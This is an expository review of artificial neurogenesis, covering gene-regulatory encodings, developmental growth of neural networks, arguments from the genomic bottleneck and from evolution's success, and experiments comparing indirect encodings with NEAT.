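# Growing and evolving general machine intelligence: artificial neurogenesis, gene-regulatory encodings and open-ended evolution

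## The proposal and the biology behind it

Artificial neurogenesis means building an artificial neural network by simulated growth. A program starts with one or a few cells, which divide, specialise and connect until they form a network. Some researchers see this as a route to general machine intelligence, meaning software that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. They reason from how brains came about. Evolution acted on genomes, genomes controlled how nervous systems grew, and the animals with those nervous systems learned from experience. They propose running that process, or a shortened form of it, in software.

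Kowaliw, Bredeche and Doursat (2014), in *Growing Adaptive Machines*, wanted to write programs that generate neural networks which can then learn, and thought this possible "because nature routinely does so". Pontes-Filho and Nichele (2019), in *A Conceptual Bio-Inspired Framework for the Evolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, explicitly aimed at general intelligence. They proposed a conceptual framework in which evolution alters a network's wiring plan, the types of its neurons and the way it learns. Connection strengths are not inherited, so each new network has to learn from scratch. They hoped for only the simplest form of general intelligence from this.

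### Genes, cells and connections

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Some proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell reads them. A set of genes that regulate one another in this way is a gene regulatory network (GRN). In software, a GRN is a small dynamical system that controls what each simulated cell does.

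Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome, yet a neuron and a liver cell differ greatly because different genes are active in each. These differences begin with a cell's position, which it can detect through morphogens. A morphogen is a chemical signal that spreads from a source, so its concentration falls with distance. A cell can turn on one gene at a high concentration and another at a low one. Feedback then makes the difference last. If a protein promotes its own production, its gene stays on after the original signal has gone.

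In *Development and Evolution of Neural Networks in an Artificial Chemistry* (1998), Astor and Adami modelled this with arithmetic. Their cells sit on a hexagonal grid through which simulated chemicals diffuse, and each gene has a condition and an action. One condition adds the concentrations of two chemicals and multiplies the sum by the concentration of a third. Concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 give (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.4, which sets how much protein the cell makes or how likely it is to divide. Genes can also regulate each other through feedback. In a genome of eleven genes that Astor and Adami wrote by hand, one gene makes the founding cell divide and start making an internal protein when it senses a chemical from a sensor cell. A second gene makes more of that protein wherever some is already present, and the protein blocks the first gene, so the founding cell never repeats the step.

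Neurons next form connections. A young neuron is roughly a ball that puts out sprouts. One sprout becomes the axon, which carries signals away from the cell, and others become dendrites, which receive signals. A growth cone at the axon's tip senses chemicals and steers along their gradients. According to Kowaliw and colleagues, dendrites grow toward regions marked by diffusing signals, not toward particular cells. Some axons grow a fixed distance along a gradient, while others travel a long way in stages and need many guidance cells.

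This gives only a rough wiring plan, and the growing nervous system makes more neurons and connections than it will keep. Neural activity helps determine which synapses, the junctions between neurons, survive. Immune cells called microglia help prune synapses, and *FlowGenesis* (2026) cites experiments in which synapse loss depended partly on neural activity and partly on complement, a group of immune proteins. The remaining synapses can also change in strength. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are repeatedly active together, and biologists have since found many mechanisms by which activity alters synapses.

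Overproduction followed by competition matches the nerve supply to the amount of target tissue. Fewer axons and contacts remain when experimenters cut the target tissue out of an embryo, and more remain when they graft on an extra limb. A mutation that enlarges a limb therefore does not need a second mutation to supply it with nerves. Kowaliw and colleagues consider this an important reason for the nervous system's evolvability, meaning how often random changes to a genome yield useful variants.

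### Three nested loops

Evolution changes genomes over generations. Growth turns one genome into one nervous system over days to years. Learning changes that nervous system over seconds to days. These processes are nested, because selection cannot act on a genome until a body has grown from it and has had some time to learn. In software, this nesting multiplies the computation. A search that keeps 100 genomes for 1,000 generations, and replaces all of them each generation, has to grow and train 100,000 networks.

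The growth step has a compact description, which Kowaliw and colleagues write as a chain of mappings:

Γ × E → Φ → ℝⁿ

Here Γ is the set of possible genomes, E the set of environments and Φ the set of possible networks. The first arrow is growth, which takes a genome and an environment and yields a network. The second is the fitness function, which scores the network with one or more numbers. Evolution alters only the genome. A direct encoding lists every neuron and connection separately, so the genome is no smaller than the network. The genome can be far smaller with an indirect encoding, which holds rules that generate many neurons and connections. However, a change to one rule takes effect everywhere the rule applies, so a small mutation can ruin the whole design.

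The loops overlap. Young brains grow and learn at the same time, often by the same mechanisms. Learning can also steer evolution, which is known as the Baldwin effect. If a behaviour is useful enough for every generation to learn it, selection favours individuals born closer to having it already. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) notes that this makes later learning faster and more reliable but less flexible. The same paper draws on a different set of three loops, with no separate loop for growth. Evolution shapes how an animal learns a family of tasks, which in turn shapes how it learns a single task. In the paper's experiments, optimisation failed when the set-up ignored the multiple levels of learning.

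Standard deep learning automates the innermost loop. People choose the design: how many artificial neurons, in what layers, with what connections. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the usual account of the rest. Each neuron computes

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b),

where the xᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢ are the weights (the strengths of its connections), b is an offset and f is a nonlinear function. Training begins from small random values and changes each weight or offset α by gradient descent:

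α_new = α − γ · dC/dα.

C is the network's average error over the training examples, and γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, so gradient descent needs the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. An evolutionary search needs only a score, so it can alter things that have no slope, such as whether a cell divides. But one score for a whole network carries much less information than a separate slope for each of its weights.

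Erden and Faltings want to replace this design paradigm with a new one. They object that a network loses old knowledge when it trains on a new task, and that nobody can read or re-engineer its internal structure. Their own illustration weakens the first objection, because a network keeps its earlier skill if it trains on both tasks together or replays old examples while it learns the new task. They reply that storing and replaying examples becomes impractical over a long lifetime.

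### From rewriting rules to simulated embryos

Early attempts to evolve a network's layout used direct encodings. For a network of N neurons, the genome was an N × N table written out as a string, with a 1 for each connection present and a 0 for each one absent. Searches slowed badly as N grew. In *Designing Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Graph Generation System* (1990), Kitano replaced the table in the genome with a grammar adapted from L-systems, which the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer had devised to model plants. Each rule replaces one symbol with a 2 × 2 block of symbols, so a single symbol grows into a 2 × 2 table, then 4 × 4, then 8 × 8, and the last round fills in the zeros and ones. Ten rounds would produce a table with more than a million entries, which need not take more rules than a smaller table would.

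Kitano reported a large speed-up and better scaling. According to Shemer's (1998) summary in *Artificial life Seminar 1998*, the networks had to reproduce an input pattern at their output after passing it through a middle layer, with four or eight units at each end. Each candidate first had ten rounds of backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes that gradient descent needs, and its remaining error then determined its fitness. The first of these systems therefore combined all three loops, though on very small problems.

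Gruau's (1994) thesis introduced cell division in a method he called cellular encoding. A network begins as an input, an output and a single "mother" cell between them. The genome is a tree of instructions, and every cell has a reading head that points to a place in the tree. An instruction to divide replaces the cell with two connected daughters, each of which continues reading from its own branch. Other instructions change a cell's connections or internal settings. Another sends the reading head back to an earlier point, so that one piece of genome can build the same sub-network repeatedly. Gruau wanted this kind of modularity. One of his evolved networks decided whether a string of 21 bits held an odd or even number of ones, and another tested 40 bits for symmetry.

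Astor and Adami's chemistry was far closer to that of real embryos. Their hand-written genome grows a network that can be conditioned like Pavlov's dogs. After a simulated bell and food have come together several times, the bell alone triggers the response, and the association fades if the food stops coming. They also built a system for evolving such genomes on volunteers' computers over the internet, but reported no evolved networks from it.

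By 2003 there were enough of these systems for Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen to publish *A Taxonomy for Artificial Embryogeny*. Work up to then had followed either a grammatical approach, like Kitano's, or a cell-chemistry approach, like Astor and Adami's. Stanley and Miikkulainen preferred to place each system on five scales:

- how many mechanisms decide what a cell finally becomes;
- whether a connection names its target or finds it by relative position;
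- how far the timing and order of events can vary;
- how well growth tolerates mutation;
- whether the genome itself can lengthen as evolution proceeds.

*Growing Adaptive Machines* came out of a workshop held in Paris in October 2011. In its opening chapter, *Artificial Neurogenesis*, Kowaliw, Bredeche and colleagues sorted the field into designs that borrow their layout from biology, designs that simulate development, and designs in which learning does most of the construction. They put deep learning in the first group, as a layered structure modelled on biology, so they did not see growth and deep learning as rivals.

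Later systems combine these ingredients differently. In *The Evolution of Artificial Neurogenesis* (2016), Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and Luga proposed, before they had results, that an evolved GRN control every cell. Its inputs include the morphogen levels at an axon's tip, the connection's present weight and a reward signal. Its output determines whether the axon moves, branches, dies or waits, and how much the weight changes. In *MorphoNAS* (2025), the genome sets how fast cells secrete morphogens, how those morphogens spread and inhibit one another, and at what thresholds cells respond. In the paper's illustration, one progenitor cell grows into a network of 10 neurons and 36 connections in 200 steps. *Structure as Computation* (2026) uses fixed regulatory rules to grow a circuit of 85 neurons from one stem cell, and then trains it. Other work mostly leaves growth aside. In *Born to Learn*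 (2017), Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi reviewed networks that evolve and then keep changing their connections throughout life. Jeff Clune's AI-generating algorithms would also automate the invention of learning environments.

| Programme | Evolution | Growth | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deep learning | People choose the design | None | Gradient descent |
| Kitano | Genetic algorithm | Rewriting rules | Backpropagation |
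| Gruau | Genetic algorithm | Dividing cells | In some variants |
| Astor and Adami | Search built, no results reported | Cells, genes and diffusing chemicals | Conditioning |
| Soltoggio and colleagues | Yes | Minor role | Lifelong change in connections |
| Wilson and colleagues | Yes, of the GRN | Axons follow morphogens | The GRN adjusts weights |
| *Structure as Computation* | None, fixed rules | From one stem cell | Training after growth |
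| *FlowGenesis* | None | Neurons split or disappear | Goes on alongside growth |

### How much of the biology to copy

At the functionalist level, an engineer reproduces what a biological process does, in whatever form is convenient. Kitano's rewriting rules work at this level because they produce repeated structure from a short genome without simulating cells.

At the materialist level, engineers reproduce the physical mechanism, including cells, genes, ion channels and molecules. They suspect that some of what brains can do depends on details that a simplified model would leave out.

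"Materialist" here refers to an engineering choice. In philosophy, functionalists hold that something is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, and most are also materialists, since they think physical things fill those roles.

Nearly all the work so far lies towards the functionalist end. Soltoggio and colleagues describe the field's main idea as to "abstract the principles from the medium" of biology. Wilson and colleagues say that their GRN is for computing and does not simulate how proteins interact. Astor and Adami went further towards mechanism than most, but still warned that their biological vocabulary was only an analogy.

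### What has to be true

The proposal rests on a chain of claims, and a failure at any link would undo it or at least change what it recommends.

1. Gene-like, indirect encodings help search. They have to find good networks faster than a plain list of connections does, on problems that people care about and not only on problems whose regular patterns suit a short set of rules.
2. Growth yields useful structure. A grown network should learn better, or survive damage better, than one of the same size that a person laid out or a random process wired up.
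3. Evolution can be kept going. Natural evolution has gone on producing new forms for billions of years, whereas a search that settles on one good answer and stops would never get from simple reflexes to general intelligence.
4. The cost is payable. Nature ran its search on a whole planet, so the software version has to take large shortcuts, and they must not remove whatever made the original work.
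5. Someone knows the right level of detail. Too much makes each trial slow, and too little may leave out something essential. Kowaliw and colleagues called it an open question whether the simpler models common in machine learning limit the problems a network can solve.

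## Theoretical arguments from the genome and from evolution's success

Two facts about nature make the proposal attractive even without experimental evidence. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so some compact set of rules must be enough to build a brain. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any planning. Both facts are well established, but engineers would need further assumptions to draw practical advice from either.

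### What fits in a genome

Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, give the usual counts: 3.2 billion base pairs in the human genome, and 86 billion neurons with about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses in the adult brain. Each position in the DNA holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most

3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

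A full list of connections has to name a target neuron for every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits, so the list needs

10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes.

That is over 500,000 times what the genome can hold. Ignoring the order of each neuron's roughly 1,200 outgoing synapses saves about 9 bits per synapse, but the list is still more than 400,000 times too long. The figure of 0.8 gigabytes also overstates the space available for describing the brain's wiring, since the same DNA has to encode the rest of the body.

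This mismatch, which biologists call the genomic bottleneck, appears only in animals with large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so identifying each synapse's target takes just over 8 bits, and the whole list takes about 58,000 bits. Its genome, at roughly 100 million base pairs, could hold that list more than 3,000 times over.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, inferred that the genome holds compressed wiring rules with a great deal of specific content. He thought most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Newborn animals already have highly structured connections, which let them learn very fast, while artificial networks needed enormous numbers of labelled examples. He thought engineers could get faster learners by imitating this compression, the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through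 a genomic bottleneck* (2024) adds that selection pushes ability into the genome under a wide range of conditions, because an animal that is competent at birth is fitter. The paper also makes the idea testable by turning it into an algorithm.

The same figures can support a different inference from Zador's. If so little fits in the genome, perhaps it mainly stores a general learning algorithm, and experience supplies the rest. Khan and Venkatesan reason partly this way, since they expect learning to make up for whatever a genome cannot specify. Engineers who accept Zador's inference would work on the wiring a network starts with, while those who accept this one would work on the learning rule and supply more data.

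The genome has ample room for a learning algorithm, innate wiring rules or a mixture, so its size is compatible with both views. A program that trains a simple network by gradient descent takes up a few kilobytes, and wiring rules a thousand times longer would still fill less than 1% of the genome. Specifying one exact brain would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, but the genome doesn't need to do that. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to a few hundred nearby cells of that type" fixes the general pattern and leaves the choice of partners to chance. Those random choices account for some of the 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, but neither genes nor learning has to supply them. The count therefore doesn't show how much of the wiring that matters is inherited and how much comes from experience. Behaviour is better evidence. A foal walks within hours of birth, which favours Zador's view for walking. The rival view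 fits reading better, because children learn to read although writing is too recent for evolution to have built a circuit for it.

### Two arguments from evolution

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this argument as two premises in 2010: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

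Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two different arguments in this. Both begin with the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not very hard for an evolutionary process to produce.

The argument from problem difficulty adds the premises that anything fairly easy for evolution to produce cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use, and that engineers will probably manage anything that is not extremely difficult before too long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection on a human timescale. Running evolution in software should then produce results like nature's, including human-level intelligence.

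Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is a reason to evolve anything. The argument from problem difficulty supports hand-designed deep learning just as well. It also requires an independent reason to trust engineers' ingenuity, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that a person with enough of that trust would not need the evolutionary argument. They also doubt the premise about computing in the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because a straightforward rerun of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. For that argument to work, a more efficient search would have to reduce the computation required by a very large factor.

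### What evolved observers can infer

Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on premise 2, even though it looks harmless. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This observation selection effect matters in practice because, if Earth was extraordinarily lucky, an engineer who reran its evolution once would almost certainly not get human-level intelligence.

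How much people can infer from their own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wants to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

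Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, here everyone the coin toss created. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number from 1 to 10 is certain given heads and has a chance of 10/1,000 given tails, so

P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

The self-indication assumption adds the principle that her existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Her room number raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so she ends up assigning 50% to each.

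If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether intelligence is common or rare in the universe. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't change the odds that intelligence evolves easily. Self-indication multiplies those odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because a world where intelligence evolves easily contains that many times more observers like us. Even if other evidence made a world where intelligence rarely evolves 10²⁴ times more probable, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 against that world.

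Self-indication thus supports premise 2 almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a reason to be wary of it. By the same reasoning, anyone who assigns any initial probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. Self-indication also favours intelligence that takes billions of years to evolve but arrives fairly reliably over intelligence that evolves very easily. If minds usually arose quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens.

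People who reject self-indication can still learn from traits that observers do not need, such as echolocation, which is Shulman and Bostrom's example. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as probable as the lower one, because humans would have been here to look either way.

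Evolution got from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving more than once, which is evidence against any theory that puts an enormous barrier between the two. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

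It does not rule out other barriers. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been unlikely to evolve. A shared inheritance also helped eyes evolve in many lineages, all of which used opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Crow or octopus brains might also work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program beats people at chess but can do nothing else. And no other living species has reached human level, though humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche. In slides on the question, Shulman narrowed the options to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence is hard, or the ancestral worm happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

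### Hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth is further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Nothing obvious links the pace of evolution to the life of a star, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long to evolve. If it typically took far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never evolve intelligence and the few that do tend to evolve it late.

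He pictured a small number of "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. Suppose n of them must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year. The probability of finishing them all by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that finish within their habitable period T, the average finishing time is

n/(n + 1) × T,

and both the gaps between steps and the time left over at the end average T/(n + 1). With half the time gone, n comes out at about 1, and Carter allowed for one or two steps. Later models give the biosphere only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which means that 70–80% of the time has gone and raises the best fit to between two and four.

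The economist Robin Hanson explained the even spacing with an analogy to locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. In those successes, locks that would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours each take about the same fraction of an hour, because any slower run would have failed. We therefore can't tell from a success how hard the hard steps were, but we can limit how many there were. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion years left, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that evolve intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

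Shulman and Bostrom argue that Carter's reasoning weakens premise 2 because it implies that intelligence is rare. But it also implies that only a handful of evolutionary steps were hard, with very probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Evolution therefore cannot have relied on luck for hundreds of separate improvements to the brain. However, the timing of evolution on Earth could not reveal whether life on most planets quickly got stuck with an early nervous system design that does not scale.

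Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most often named candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, roughly as Carter's model predicts. Each step also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

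However, a step can look unique for other reasons. Evidence of other cases may have been lost. An amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis 90 to 140 million years ago, in much the same way as the ancestors of algae and plants had over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that complex cells had done this only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. The first success may also prevent later ones by filling the niche or by destroying the conditions it arose in. For example, life began in an oxygen-free atmosphere, which oxygen-producing microbes later ended.

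Carter could not think of a reason for a long delay, but Mills and colleagues then propose one. They argue that intelligence arrived late because Earth was slow to become suitable for it. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and the air held almost none for the first 52% of Earth's history. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed.

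They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. It requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, since otherwise the improbability merely moves from biology to geology. Telescopes may eventually help test it, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on Earth-like planets if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. A wait for oxygen would be good news for software, because a simulation would not need to reproduce it. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that such built-in waits reduce the number of hard steps that the timing allows. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible than the selection effect alone would suggest, though nobody has established it.

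### Borrowing principles instead of rerunning evolution

Even if evolution found intelligence easily, engineers would still need to know which features of evolution made that possible. Erden and Faltings look for the answer in the history of evolutionary theory. The Modern Synthesis, which combined Darwin's theory of selection with Mendel's genetics, dominated the twentieth century. It described evolution as a gradual change in the frequency of genes and left out how genes build a body. Erden and Faltings see the same approach in machine learning, which improves a network in many small steps and treats its internal structure as irrelevant. Evolutionary developmental biology has since filled the gap in evolutionary theory, and they think three of its principles could help fill the corresponding gap in machine learning.

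Regulatory connections let a gene act in some circumstances and not in others. Some butterflies, for example, can develop different camouflage for different surroundings, so the species need not settle for a colour that is mediocre everywhere. In somatic variation and selection, a single body produces many variants of a part and keeps those that work, as it does with immune cells and young synapses. Weak linkage means that parts influence each other through simple signals, so evolution can recombine them easily. By contrast, a piece cut out of one neural network seldom works in another, because its outputs are finely tuned to the weights that received them.

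Erden and Faltings do not recommend evolving a genome and growing a network from it, because they consider this resource-intensive and see no clear advantage so far for the problems they care about. Their argument therefore supports copying the functions of development but gives little support to simulating embryos.

The analogy rests on a shared weakness, which does not prove that the same remedy suits both fields. Erden and Faltings are also too harsh on machine learning. They hold that earlier learning helps with a new task only if the tasks are very alike, but a language model trained on general text can pick up many new tasks from a few examples. They also say that neural networks have nothing like regulatory connections. Many networks contain gates, in which one signal multiplies another and can switch it off, though the designers decide in advance where the gates go.

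The case is stronger where it leads to working systems. Erden and Faltings (2024), in *Directed Structural Adaptation to Overcome Statistical Conflicts and Enable Continual Learning*, built a system called DIRAD around regulatory connections. Suppose one training example pushes a weight up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. The average push is zero, so gradient descent stops changing the weight, even though either change would reduce the error on one of the examples. DIRAD finds weights where nonzero pushes cancel and replaces each one with a node that multiplies the signal by a factor between −1 and 3. The factor starts at 1, so nothing changes at first. The network then learns to control the factor from another input, which lets it reverse the signal for some examples and leave it alone for others. Erden and Faltings proved that this growth can continue, given enough resources and numerical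 precision, until the conflicting pushes no longer correlate with any product of the available inputs. They suspect, but have not proved, that the network has then found the best possible solution.

The researchers tested DIRAD on telling apart pairs of handwritten digits, using small images from MNIST, a standard collection. In a typical run it needed 6 hidden nodes and 15 connections. They compared this with an ordinary network with 16 hidden neurons, which would have 3,296 connections, but they only calculated its size and did not train it. The choice of network also favors DIRAD, because a network with no hidden layer has just 196 connections from the pixels to a single output, and that is usually enough to tell two of these digits apart.

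A second part, PREVAL, determines when to start a new network. It learns to predict a finished network's inputs and internal states from its higher-level states, and treats poor predictions as a sign of unfamiliar data. The system was then given three pairs of digits in turn, with eight runs at each of four settings.

| Pairs of digits seen | Accuracy on all of them, best setting | If only the latest pair survived | Random guessing |
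|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 71% | 33% | 17% |

It clearly kept much of what it had learned, although at some settings it failed to detect a new pair in three of the eight runs. The reference figures are again calculated, and the experiment included no rival method for continual learning.

The other system, Modelleyen, relies on variation, selection and weak linkage. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning*, illustrate it with an event Y that happens when X0 is on and X2 is off. Y first occurs with X0 and X1 on, so the system provisionally links it to both. When Y occurs with X0 alone, the system drops X1. When X0, X2 and X3 are on and Y fails to occur, it marks X2 and X3 as possible blockers, and it drops X3 once X2 alone proves sufficient to block Y. Each unit begins with too many links and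 prunes them. Erden and Faltings proved that pruning never changes a unit's response to a case it has already encountered, except on the single occasion when the unit acquires its blockers.

In a small artificial world whose rules changed from time to time, an agent using Modelleyen averaged 46 steps to reach its goal while learning the hardest version. When it returned to that version after learning two others, with learning switched off, it averaged 10. The only baseline, an agent that acted at random, averaged 276. When two irrelevant signals flickered at random, the Modelleyen agent's average on return rose to 122 steps, and results varied widely over the five trials.

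An extended version learned MNIST digits one class at a time. After ten rounds it recognised 85% of images with three classes, 60% with five and 50% with all ten, and its accuracy on earlier classes held steady as new ones arrived. Ordinary networks, tested only with three classes, kept forgetting. A fully connected one was still losing more than half its accuracy after ten rounds, and a convolutional one, the usual type for images, repeatedly lost everything. Erden and Faltings left out existing continual-learning methods because these need stored examples or marked boundaries between tasks, but they accept that such methods can retain almost everything when those are available. An ordinary network that replays old examples would have been the most useful comparison, because 50% on ten digits is low accuracy to accept in exchange for not storing examples.

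## Controlled experiments on gene-regulatory and other indirect encodings

The proposal's first claim is that a compact, gene-like genome helps evolution find good networks. An indirect encoding does make the genome smaller. A network of 1,000 neurons, where any neuron may connect to any other or to itself, has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible connections. A direct encoding stores a number for each one, while indirect encodings of a plausible size need far fewer numbers.

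| Encoding | What the genome holds | Numbers for 1,000 neurons | Numbers for 2,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Every connection's weight | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| GRN with 20 genes and 5 morphogens | 400 gene-to-gene weights, 100 morphogen-to-gene weights, 20 thresholds, 20 decay rates | 540 | 540 |
| Small weight-generating network | Three layers of 16 neurons that turn the positions of two neurons into one weight | 641 | 641 |

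However, the short genomes can encode far fewer networks. If each number takes 8 bits, the GRN genome has at most 2⁴³²⁰ possible versions, against 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the direct one, so it can build only a tiny fraction of the networks of this size. The short genome helps evolution only if good networks are much more common in that fraction than among all networks of this size. Whether they are depends on the problem and has to be tested by experiment.

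### How a simulated gene network controls a cell

A GRN can be a set of differential equations. In a simple version, gene i has a level xᵢ, which changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + vᵢM + bᵢ) − δᵢxᵢ.

The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if gene j promotes gene i and negative if gene j represses it. M is the local morphogen level, vᵢ is gene i's sensitivity to the morphogen, and bᵢ is a threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum into a production rate between 0 and 1. The last term is decay at rate δᵢ. Gene i's level stops changing when production equals decay, and if δᵢ = 1 it settles at the value of σ.

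Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two cells share a genome of three genes: A responds to the morphogen, D triggers division and N turns the cell into a neuron. All three decay at rate 1, and their weighted sums are

- A: 10M − 5
- D: 8A − 4N − 2
- N: 3 − 8D

One cell sits near the morphogen's source, where M = 0.9. Its sum for A is 10 × 0.9 − 5 = 4, so A settles at σ(4) = 0.98. This pushes D almost to 1, and D then shuts off N. In the other cell M is only 0.2, so the sum for A is −3 and A settles at 0.05. D stays off, so nothing represses N, and N rises to 0.95.

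| Cell | M | A | D | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the source | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Divides |
| Far from the source | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | Becomes a neuron |

The program has to wait for the levels to settle before it acts on them. If all three genes start at zero, N is higher than D at first in both cells.

A mutation that changes the −5 in the first sum to −1 raises A in the far cell to 0.73. This is enough to switch D on, so both cells divide. In an embryo of thousands of cells, the same mutation would enlarge the whole dividing region, whereas a direct encoding would need a separate mutation for each cell.

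Many systems use an all-or-nothing version that takes less computation. The textbook chapter *Indirect encodings* gives two rules as an example: if A is present and B is not, make C; if A and C are both present, make B. A cell that starts with A makes C, then B, and then stops. The chapter calls the approach potentially powerful but difficult to take advantage of.

### Gene regulation in a board game

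Experiments usually compare indirect encodings with NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), a direct encoding. NEAT starts with very small networks, and mutations lengthen the genome by adding neurons and connections one at a time. Each addition carries a historical label, so the program can line up corresponding parts when it crosses two parents. NEAT also sorts the population into species of similar networks, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with mature ones.

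*Acquiring evolvability through adaptive representations* (Reisinger and Miikkulainen, 2007) compared three encodings on a game called Nothello. As in Othello, players trap and flip each other's pieces, but the board is a diamond of 36 squares and the player with the fewest pieces wins. Each evolved network scored board positions, and the program looked one move ahead and used those scores to choose its move. A network's fitness came from games against a random sample of the rest of the population, so the test became harder as the population improved.

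Their GRN consists of rules, each with a condition and some products, which become neurons. When existing products resemble a rule's condition closely enough, the rule produces new ones and connects the old neurons to the new. In one example, product B appears early and acquires an inhibitory connection to itself. B is similar to C, so it triggers the rule for C, which creates two hidden neurons, H and D. D then creates the output neuron, K. Evolution alters the rules and how close a match has to be. A product can therefore drift for many generations without any effect until it is close enough to a rule's condition to trigger the rule.

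The GRN encoding produced better players sooner than either of the two methods it was compared with. One was NEAT. The other evolved only the weights of features, according to Miikkulainen's (2026) slides for *Open-ended Neuroevolution*. Reisinger and Miikkulainen also reported that their encoding made the search more efficient with "several times fewer parameters". This saving is modest compared with the thousandfold reductions possible in theory, because networks for a 36-square board are already small.

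To measure evolvability, the researchers mutated evolved genomes by increasing amounts and recorded how well the offspring played. Offspring of the GRN genomes kept much more of their parents' skill than offspring of the NEAT genomes. This is evidence that the GRN genomes had become more tolerant of mutation, but tolerance alone doesn't make a genome evolvable. If mutations had no effect, offspring would keep all of their parents' skill but never improve. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because the GRN populations improved faster and random mutations came to produce highly structured variation that was absent at the start.

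The cause of the advantage is less clear. The evolved GRN networks contained many loops, through which a neuron's output can affect its own later input, while the NEAT networks had none. The two encodings also differed in how many parameters they used and in whether evolution could adjust the way genes map onto networks. Any of these differences might explain the better play, and the experiment did not include an indirect encoding without gene regulation for comparison.

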